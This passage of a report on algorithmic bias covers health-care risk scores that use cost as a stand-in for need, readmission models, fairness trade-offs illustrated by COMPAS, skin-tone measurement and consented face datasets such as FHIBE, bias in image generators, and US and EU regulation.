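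Avoidable cost has a different flaw. People without a regular doctor may go to an emergency department for problems that a clinic could have handled, so this label can give a high score to someone who is poorly served rather than very ill. That may be an advantage for a care management programme, since a nurse who arranges regular appointments could help such a person more than most patients.

The programme's purpose was to benefit patients, but all three labels measure something easier to record. If a nurse can do more for moderately ill patients than for the sickest, even a perfect prediction of illness would select the wrong people. A hospital could test this by assigning some places by lottery among patients with a wide range of scores, then comparing the later health of those who won places with that of those who did not. It would also learn whether Black and White patients benefited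 equally. The published experiments show who would have been selected, but no patient received care based on the results, so nobody can say without such a trial how much changing the label would improve health.

The rise in the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7% also comes from only one hospital. Relabelling should change the share less where Black and White patients have more similar access to care.

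Some proposed repairs would not change the label. In 2021 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality asked the public about bias in health algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 responses. One response's suggestions included keeping a model that might be biased and setting different thresholds. A lower threshold for Black patients would bring more of them into the programme, but the model would still rank patients within each race by expected cost. A sick White patient who could not afford time off work to see a doctor would still rank below a healthier White patient who could. A better label would help both that patient and the Black patients whom the cost score had missed.

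### When extra inputs make a cost model worse

Many developers do not have a better label to switch to. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues asked what these developers can do if they have to keep predicting a proxy, and used the health audit as a test case. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, using the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The complex model had 150 inputs, covering demographics, current health and past spending. The simple model used only the 128 inputs about current health. They checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

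The simple model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients, even though it used less information and the same flawed label.

Past spending partly reflects how sick a patient is, which a health record already captures fairly well. It also reflects how easily the patient gets care, which is useful for predicting next year's bill but misleading about next year's illness.

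Their main theorem makes it possible to calculate when an extra input does harm. Take two equally large groups of patients with identical health records, one with high past spending and one with low. Next year the first group will cost $12,000 each and the second $8,000. A simple model, which cannot see past spending, predicts $10,000 for everyone. A complex model predicts both costs correctly. Now suppose that the hospital could measure the care that each patient really needs, also in dollars:

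| Real need, high and low spenders | Error of simple model | Error of complex model |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 and $10,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $10,500 and $9,500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| $11,000 and $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $11,500 and $8,500 | $1,500 | $500 |

Past spending shifts the complex model's predictions by $2,000 in each direction. This improves the predictions only if real need differs in the same direction by more than half that amount. In the second row, high spenders are somewhat sicker, so past spending does help indicate need, but the hospital would still predict need more accurately by ignoring it. In general, if *M* is the change that the extra inputs make to a prediction and *Y* is the true outcome, the extra inputs raise the mean squared error whenever the average of *M*² is greater than twice the average of *M* × *Y*.

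The case study does not show that past spending alone was the cause. The complex model also used age, sex and race, though the commercial algorithm did not use race. Because all 22 extra inputs were dropped together, their separate effects are unknown. The patient records were artificial, and the measure of need was again a count of recorded conditions.

Removing inputs is also a second-best remedy, because the simple model still predicted cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome where possible, even if only for a small group of patients, since a sample too small to train a new model might still be large enough to show which inputs do harm. If a developer cannot collect even a small sample, the researchers suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs remains sound.

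### Checks on readmission models

Hospitals also use models to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that staff can plan extra follow-up. Since 2012, Medicare has fined hospitals with too many readmissions. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reviewed four such models: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one from the Johns Hopkins ACG system. Other researchers had tested all four in new populations, but none of those tests compared accuracy for Black and White patients.

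The review also questioned the use of readmission as the label. Readmission is a use of health care, so it depends on insurance, local hospitals and a patient's willingness to return, as well as on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had made the same objection to cost. The checklist could only flag a risk of bias, however, and data were needed to measure the bias itself.

In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) supplied some of the missing measurements, using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. The table compares the readmission rates that two of the models predicted with the actual rates.

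| Model and state | White patients, predicted | White patients, actual | Black patients, predicted | Black patients, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 12.9% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| LACE, Florida | 14.8% | 13.9% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 11.6% | 11.1% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 14.1% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 17.1% |

LACE and HOSPITAL both overestimated readmissions for Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. In Maryland, LACE overestimated the readmission rate by 46% for Black patients and 16% for White patients. HOSPITAL's estimates were closer, even though the researchers had to run it without two blood test results that their data lacked. Across the models they tested, White patients had higher false negative rates and Black patients had higher false positive rates.

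The errors ran in the opposite direction from those of the cost score, which had ranked Black patients too low. One likely reason is that the two models count different kinds of health care. LACE gives points for recent emergency visits, and Black patients in the 2019 audit had nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients but fewer outpatient visits. A model that relies on past use of care can therefore err in either direction, depending on which kind of care it counts.

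It is unclear which group these errors harm. If a high score brings a follow-up call from a nurse, a false positive gets a patient help, and White patients are worse off because the model misses them more often. But some Black patients counted as false positives may have needed to go back to hospital and been unable to, in which case the model correctly identified their need. The discharge records cannot distinguish these cases, and Wang and colleagues caution against taking such error rates at face value. The gaps also varied in size and direction between hospitals, so a hospital cannot rely on a statewide average to judge how a model treats its own patients.

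### Whether hospitals still use cost-based scores

The number of health systems that still select patients by predicted cost is not publicly known. No US register lists the scores that hospitals and insurers use or the labels those scores predict. In 2021 one payer told the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management, according to Jain and colleagues. It was the only payer to respond, and it did not say what those algorithms predicted.

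More recent publications do little to fill the gap. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* treats the use of cost as a stand-in for need as a recurrent failure, but it relies on the 2019 case and does not survey products on sale in 2026. Cost remains an attractive label because insurers still hold complete payment records and a new label takes work to define and maintain. Some vendors have probably not switched, but this is an inference from those incentives.

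US law now gives hospitals a reason to check their risk scores for racial disparities, and they can do so without the vendor's help. The check requires last year's scores, this year's diagnoses and laboratory results, and patients' recorded race. Most large hospitals have all of these.

### The federal rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In spring 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule on how to apply it. One provision, § 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include artificial intelligence, paper flowcharts and simple formulas. Their uses may include screening, risk prediction, diagnosis and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients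 gain protections against discrimination*. A score that helps decide who gets a care manager fits that description well.

According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the rule binds any health programme that receives federal financial assistance, even in part, any programme run by a federal agency, and bodies created under Title I of the Affordable Care Act, such as its insurance marketplaces. It covers many insurers and nearly all hospitals, because hospitals accept Medicare or Medicaid. A software company is not bound merely because it sells a tool, so the legal risk falls on the hospital that uses it.

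These organisations have three duties:

1. They must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
2. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The first duty took effect on 5 July 2024, the earliest of the rule's staggered dates, and the other two on 1 May 2025.

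The second duty directs hospitals to look at a tool's inputs. That suits formulas that include race, such as the older equation for kidney function, but not the cost score, where the problem was a biased label. The commercial algorithm did not use race. A hospital would still have had to identify it because it used age and sex, but someone reviewing those two inputs might never have thought to ask about cost. The simple model of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also predicted cost, but it did not use age, sex or race. It might fall outside the second and third duties, unless diagnoses count as a measure of disability. In that case the general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for a problem.

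The rule has other gaps. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that supports the provision, notes in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition because they do not directly affect patient care. The rule also does not require hospitals to publish which tools they found or what they did about them, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has changed anything.

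The provision has survived one legal challenge to the wider rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS listed the affected provisions, which did not include § 92.210, and confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force.

On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a second change that may matter more, a final rule ending liability for discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes, and HHS regulations had long applied it to practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's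 *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

The case against the cost score is entirely about its effects. Nobody has shown that Optum or the hospital meant to disadvantage Black patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and the July rule amended the Title VI regulations, so a hospital accused of using a biased score could now argue that it is liable only if it intended to discriminate. The rule left the text of § 92.210 in place, and how far it weakens that provision is unsettled. In 2019 New York's regulators relied on state law, which the federal change does not repeal.

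## The dispute over evaluating systems by group

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had published no error rates by gender or skin type when Buolamwini and Gebru tested their products, so customers had to wait for outsiders to measure them. Researchers soon proposed that developers routinely report such figures themselves. Few people in the field now object to the general idea. The dispute is over which errors to compare, how to define the groups, and whether equal error rates would make a system acceptable.

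### How reporting by group became a norm

Reporting results by group began earlier in medicine than in software. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) note that the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender in 1998. They proposed a similar practice for software, in which a one- or two-page document called a model card accompanies each trained model. The card describes the model's purpose, the data used to test it, the decision threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. It also gives results, with confidence intervals, for single groups, such as women, and for combined ones, such as older women.

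The proposal drew directly on *Gender Shades*. Gebru and Raji were among its nine authors, and it cites the audit as a case of errors that came to light only after the software was in use. Its sample card describes a smile detector tested on celebrity photographs with labels for gender and age but not skin type. The card includes a warning about this omission, again citing *Gender Shades*. The results by gender and age showed that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it gave that label to people in other groups.

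In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a document to accompany a dataset, called a datasheet after the specification sheets that come with electronic components. Their introduction uses *Gender Shades* as its first example. They ask dataset creators which subpopulations the data identify, how many people belong to each, and whether those people consented and can withdraw their consent. Answering the questions was meant to make creators think about their data while they could still change it, so Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers.

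The 2019 health audit came too late to influence the original versions of either proposal, and neither kind of document would have reliably exposed the fault that the audit found. A developer could have filled in a model card for the cost-based score with reassuring results for both races, because the score predicted cost about equally well for each. Results by group are reliable only if the label measures what it should. Gebru and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a datasheet cannot prove that data measure what they should, though it may reveal that they do not.

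Model cards and datasheets both spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. These figures do not measure how many model cards report results by group. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card depends on the integrity of its writer, and they recommended outside audits as well. Outside audits had gaps too. Of the 62 that *Problematic Machine Behavior* reviewed in 2021, 21 focused on discrimination, and the review called for more work on people who belong to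 several groups at once.

Testing by group also requires suitable photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with 3% in COCO, an older, widely used dataset. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The paper cites *Gender Shades* but not the health audit. FHIBE's datasheet, by Hutiri and Hoag (2025), opens with the first question from *Datasheets for Datasets*, word for word.

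FHIBE records hairstyle, lighting, pose and much else, which helps testers look for the causes of a gap. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she" than for other participants, and Xiang and colleagues traced this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among people who use "she". A developer could respond by making the software less sensitive to hair, without collecting more women's faces. IBM's researchers lacked such detailed labels when they tried to find out whether hair explained Watson's errors.

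The detail also helps when two benchmarks disagree. Models that detect people in images did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but better on lighter-skinned people in another collection, FACET. Pose and hidden body parts were among the factors linked to the errors. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, one of the models had no significant difference in performance by skin tone. A tester using only one of these collections could easily have reported a bias in one direction and blamed skin colour for it.

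### Which errors should be equal

The best-known dispute over which measure to use concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and White defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct.

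Four quantities explain how this can happen:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who have the outcome, in this case reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do have the outcome.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags.

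They are related by the equation

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is only bookkeeping. The system correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 have the same PPV, 0.6, and the same FNR, 0.3, but different base rates:

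| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 233 | 140 |
| **False positive rate** | **47%** | **20%** |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in the other group. In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If PPV and the false negative rate were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

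Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no threshold. They wanted a score to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to receive the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who do not to receive the same average score, *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

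*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which makes the division impossible. Mullainathan later worked on the health audit, which used calibration as its main test.

People who want equal error rates argue that a Black defendant who will not reoffend is more likely to be detained than a White defendant who will not reoffend, and has done nothing to deserve it. People who favour calibration argue that judges need a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone, because otherwise they have a reason to take race into account when reading it. Equalising the false positive rates would usually mean setting a different threshold for each race or using a less accurate score. Two defendants with the same risk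 could then be treated differently because of their race, and some of the people released by mistake would harm others, often in their own neighbourhoods.

The choice also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova limited her analysis of harm to cases in which a high score brings a stricter penalty. In a care programme, a false positive means a fairly healthy patient gets a nurse, while a false negative means a sick patient goes without one. A score calibrated to illness would probably produce more false positives among Black patients, because more of them are ill, but few people would say that this harms them.

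Choosing a different fairness measure does not correct a flawed label. COMPAS is usually checked against new arrests because there is no record of every offence. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between the 51% and 39% rearrest rates exaggerates the difference in behaviour. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. The cost-based health score had the same fault, although its label understated Black patients' needs.

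Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners have taken the impossibility results too seriously. The theorems concern exact equality, but most organisations would accept a difference of a few percentage points. Bell and colleagues found that if small differences are allowed, there are often many models that nearly equalise false positives, false negatives and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately.

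The equation shows when this works. Take base rates of 50% and 40%, a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, and a PPV of 85% in the first and 80% in the second. The false positive rates are then 12.4% and 11.7%, so no measure differs by more than five points. It is harder to bring the measures close together for the groups in the table. Even with a PPV of 62.5% for A and 57.5% for B, and false negative rates of 32.5% and 27.5%, their false positive rates would still be about 40% and 23%. This agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier result that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Bell and colleagues show that "nearly" can cover a useful range of real cases. A developer should therefore do the calculation before claiming that a trade-off is unavoidable.

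Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, take the pessimistic side further. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because a model that passes every item will still fail some other possible criterion. But the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including ones nobody would care about. It is therefore a good argument against selling a "certified fair" label, but a weak one against checking the few errors that do most harm in a particular use. Smola and Smola also show that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining difference.

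### Race, skin tone and very small groups

Gender Shades grouped people by skin type, which suited a test of software that analyzes photographs. The 2019 health care audit used recorded race because it was studying unequal medical care. Anti-discrimination law generally refers to race, so a company that tests only by skin tone may not learn whether it is breaking that law.

Many image studies use skin tone as a stand-in for race, including *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), which calls the proxy imperfect. Using FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. Some of that increase would be expected because smaller groups produce more extreme results by chance. Still, a test by skin tone alone can miss a problem that affects, say,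 dark-skinned South Asians but not dark-skinned West Africans.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale used in *Gender Shades* distinguishes light skins more finely than dark ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-tone alternative, which Google has promoted for research on bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) and *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) both describe the Monk scale as addressing this weakness. FHIBE still uses Fitzpatrick types, which at least makes its results easier to compare with older ones.

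Even with a better scale, annotators can interpret the task differently. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to work out the colour of skin that the sun had not reached. Both approaches are sensible, but they can give the same face different labels. The example set for the Monk scale also included only 19 people. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that ratings on the two scales generally agreed, but that annotators may agree less when they see a patch of skin without a face. Experiments have also found that lighting can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

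*Gender Shades* reduced the effect of such mistakes by merging six types into two groups. Finer groups show more but contain fewer people. *Envisage* (2026), which tests software that previews the results of cosmetic surgery on a face, is an extreme example. It breaks down 65 cases by Monk tone, but five of the ten tones have no cases and tone 7 has four. The software preserved likeness less well for those four patients (average similarity score 0.793) than for the 58 patients with tones 5 and 6 (0.876), but as the paper notes, four cases are too few to support a firm claim.

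FHIBE is much larger but has the same problem. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and nine images may show only one or two people. A tester needs about 430 people in each group to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence. That would require more than half a million participants for all 1,234 groups.

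With so many groups, chance will also make some of them look bad. The 1,234 groups form about 760,000 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level roughly 38,000 of them would appear to differ even if the software worked equally well for everyone. To guard against this, Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and required much stronger evidence for each pair. As a result, real but modest gaps go unnoticed. A sensible tester would choose a handful of combined groups in advance, based on who is likely to be harmed, and treat any other gap as a lead to check on new data.

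### Whether to collect group data at all

Both audits needed group labels. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that some developers have decided not to check for bias at all because they see no responsible way to get such data. The affected people are then harmed by errors that nobody has measured.

Opponents argue that collecting demographic data can itself do harm. A list of people's race, gender or disability lets an auditor look for discrimination, but it would also help anyone who wanted to discriminate. People whom police already watch closely may reasonably prefer to stay out of a face database, even if the software then works worse for them. When nobody has asked the people pictured for their race and gender, researchers have to guess from appearance. Xiang and colleagues warn that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and hurt the people they misdescribe.

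People have often confused permission to use a photograph with the consent of the person in it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that a Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright but does not settle whether the person pictured agreed to anything. The same survey describes a face dataset that was meant to contain only celebrities but included people who merely had some presence online. Its creators withdrew it. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) makes a similar complaint about IBM's Diversity in Faces and adds that consent has to come beforehand, because people asked afterwards have nothing left to decide.

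*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) recommends getting explicit consent from everyone who can be identified in an image and giving them a way to revoke it. FHIBE shows that this is possible. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, which for the median person was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony collected disability and pregnancy details only from people who chose to give them, and publishes those details only as totals. The terms of use forbid training on the images, except to build tools that reduce bias.

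To build FHIBE, Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318 of them, so each published image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added around $450,000, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project for at least part of two to three years. A large company can afford this for a test set, but a training set could cost far more. Diversity in Faces had about a million images, and at FHIBE's price per collected image, a set that size would cost more than $10 million before other expenses.

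Consent also affects the measurements. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on images taken from the web. Error rates measured on FHIBE may therefore be too low, like those for the parliamentary portraits. Sony plans to replace withdrawn images, so two tests a year apart may use slightly different sets of people, and testers will need to state which version they used.

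Hospitals already hold data on patients' race, so the question for medical records is who may use it. A hospital could let an auditor analyze the records on the hospital's computers and publish only group totals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual from the published results. But the noise most distorts the results for small groups, which are often the groups the audit most needs to measure.

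On balance, the case for collecting group data for testing is strong when people have agreed to it and whoever uses the data cannot repurpose it. The case for collecting millions of faces to train fairer models is much weaker, especially since better handling of hair or lighting might remove some of the errors.

### Bans and better systems

People who favour a ban on face recognition would object even to a system that made very few mistakes and made them equally often for every group, because accuracy makes the technology dangerous. A government could use such a system to identify everybody at a protest, a clinic or a mosque, from a distance and without their knowledge. Police would decide where to put the cameras and whom to search for, so the system could still mainly affect one part of the population.

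A good test result might increase harm, because it reassures buyers, who may then use the system more. If police run 1,000 searches and 2% lead them to the wrong person, 20 people are affected. If better software cuts the rate to 0.5% and police respond by running 5,000 searches, the number rises to 25. In May 2019 San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition.

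Opponents of bans argue that without the software, police would rely more on witnesses and officers, who also misidentify strangers and whose error rates by race no laboratory publishes. They also say that a ban on searches would leave some rapists and kidnappers unidentified, against the interests of their victims. Products differ greatly, as ITIF stressed in its reading of the NIST data, so a careful buyer can avoid most of the errors that a poor choice would cause. On this view, publishing results by group does more good than a ban because it rewards companies that close the gaps, whereas a ban would remove their incentive to do so.

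This second argument works only if there is a right answer for a system to get closer to, and some uses have none. Nobody can read a person's honesty or criminal tendencies from a photograph, so equal accuracy across groups would be meaningless. Xiang and colleagues ask a model such questions to expose its biases, and they condemn asking them for any other purpose. Gender classification is a borderline case. Its output can match how other people perceive someone, but Gebru's doubt about whether it is worth perfecting has little to do with its error rate.

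The argument for better systems in police searches is reasonable but incomplete. Laboratory tests show which software makes fewer mistakes, but not how many crimes the searches solve, how often officers catch a false match, or whether people change their behaviour because they expect to be identified. Without that information, low and equal error rates can help police choose between products but do not justify buying one. Live cameras that scan every passer-by need a stronger justification than a search for one suspect, because nearly everyone they scan has done nothing to attract police attention.

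### Tests of image generators and language models

A request to an image generator for a picture of "a person" has no correct answer, so testers count how many people from each group the generator depicts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. Each generator produced 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts, or 3,200 in all. The table gives the share that face analysis software classified as showing men.

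| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| **All four** | **70.6%** | **6.3%** |

Pooling the two generators' results gives 38.5% men, which looks only moderately uneven but matches neither product. The choice of word also affected the results far more than most users would expect. The results for race, however, were similar. The software classified 96.9% of GPT's people and 95.9% of Gemini's as White, and it classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

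These numbers depend on DeepFace, a free program that estimated each face's gender and race. Such a program can have the same kind of uneven errors that *Gender Shades* exposed, so the smaller figures are doubtful, but even fairly frequent mistakes could not produce a gap as wide as 70.6% against 6.3%. The study's skin tone results are less reliable. Gemini's faces were darker on average, but Balestri notes that it often gave women blusher and warm make-up, which would affect the measurement.

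Someone still has to decide what the right mix is. Half women is an obvious target for gender. For race, a developer might aim to match the world's population, match the user's country or show every category equally, and these targets would produce very different pictures. *Who Defines Fairness?* does not claim to know the correct target and argues against building a single one into the software. That position is reasonable for a picture of "a person". A user who asks for a specific historical scene usually wants accuracy, and a fixed quota would make the picture less accurate.

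Models that combine images with language can be tested more conventionally. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of the people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as though men were the default. BLIP-2 got gender wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for those who use "he". When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave abusive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry than for others.

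The correct response to that last question is to decline it, so any answer was a failure, and the test measured how the failures were distributed. The result is limited because Xiang and colleagues chose the prompts that produced the most answers and used a list of keywords to decide what counted as abusive. Both models are also several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems people use at the end of 2026.

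A tester can send a text-only system the same request many times and change only a name or a pronoun. Otherwise identical job applications from "Emily" and "Lakisha" should get the same assessment. This method isolates the effect of a single change, which *Gender Shades* could not do. But a name can suggest age and social class as well as race, and chatbots give varying answers to identical questions, so the tester needs many names and repetitions before attributing a difference to race.

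### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines bans with testing. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and using biometric data to infer a person's race or political opinions. It also restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnap victims. These bans apply even if a system is equally accurate for everyone.

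The Act classes as high-risk most remote face identification, and software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services such as health care. These systems remain legal but must meet further conditions. Under Article 10, developers must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health, violate fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Under Article 13, developers must, where appropriate, describe in the system's instructions how well it performs for particular groups.

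Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This would have been useful for the cost-based health score. The American rule on decision support tools focuses on inputs such as race and age and addresses such assumptions less directly. However, the EU provision might not have covered the score, because a private hospital's choice of patients for extra nursing does not clearly fall within any high-risk category unless the software counts as a medical device.

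The Act also addresses the dispute over collecting group data. European data protection law normally forbids processing information about race or health without a special justification. Article 10, as adopted, allows developers of high-risk systems to process such information if they strictly need it to find and correct bias and no other data, including artificial data, would be enough. The developer must limit access to the information, must not share it, and must delete it once the bias is corrected.

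The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify whether to use equal error rates or calibration. Technical standards may settle some of this, but a developer could still satisfy one measure, fail another and argue that it had done enough. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

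### The change in US federal policy

The United States has moved in the opposite direction since 2025. In March 2024, the Biden administration's budget office told federal agencies to check AI systems that affect people's rights for algorithmic discrimination and to reduce any they found. The Trump administration's April 2025 replacement still calls for testing and impact assessments before agencies use high-impact systems, but it drops the separate duty to look for discrimination.

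Later that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability, which is liability for unintended unequal effects. The order made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, seven months before HHS did the same for health programmes.

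The administration argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination from a statistical gap, which pushes employers and others to balance their results by race instead of judging people individually. The doctrine can create that pressure, particularly where a gap reflects a true difference in the outcome and an organisation fears a lawsuit. But a rule that considers only intent would also make the cost-based health score very hard to challenge, even though that score could be corrected without a quota by using a label closer to the programme's purpose.

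Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue on that basis. Some local rules go further. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit comparing selection rates by sex, by race and by intersectional group (sex and race combined). The audit does not measure errors, so it cannot show whether the tool chose the best applicants from any group.

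Companies can still test their systems by group, but the federal changes give them less reason to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST still publishes the false match rates of face recognition software by region of birth, age and sex.
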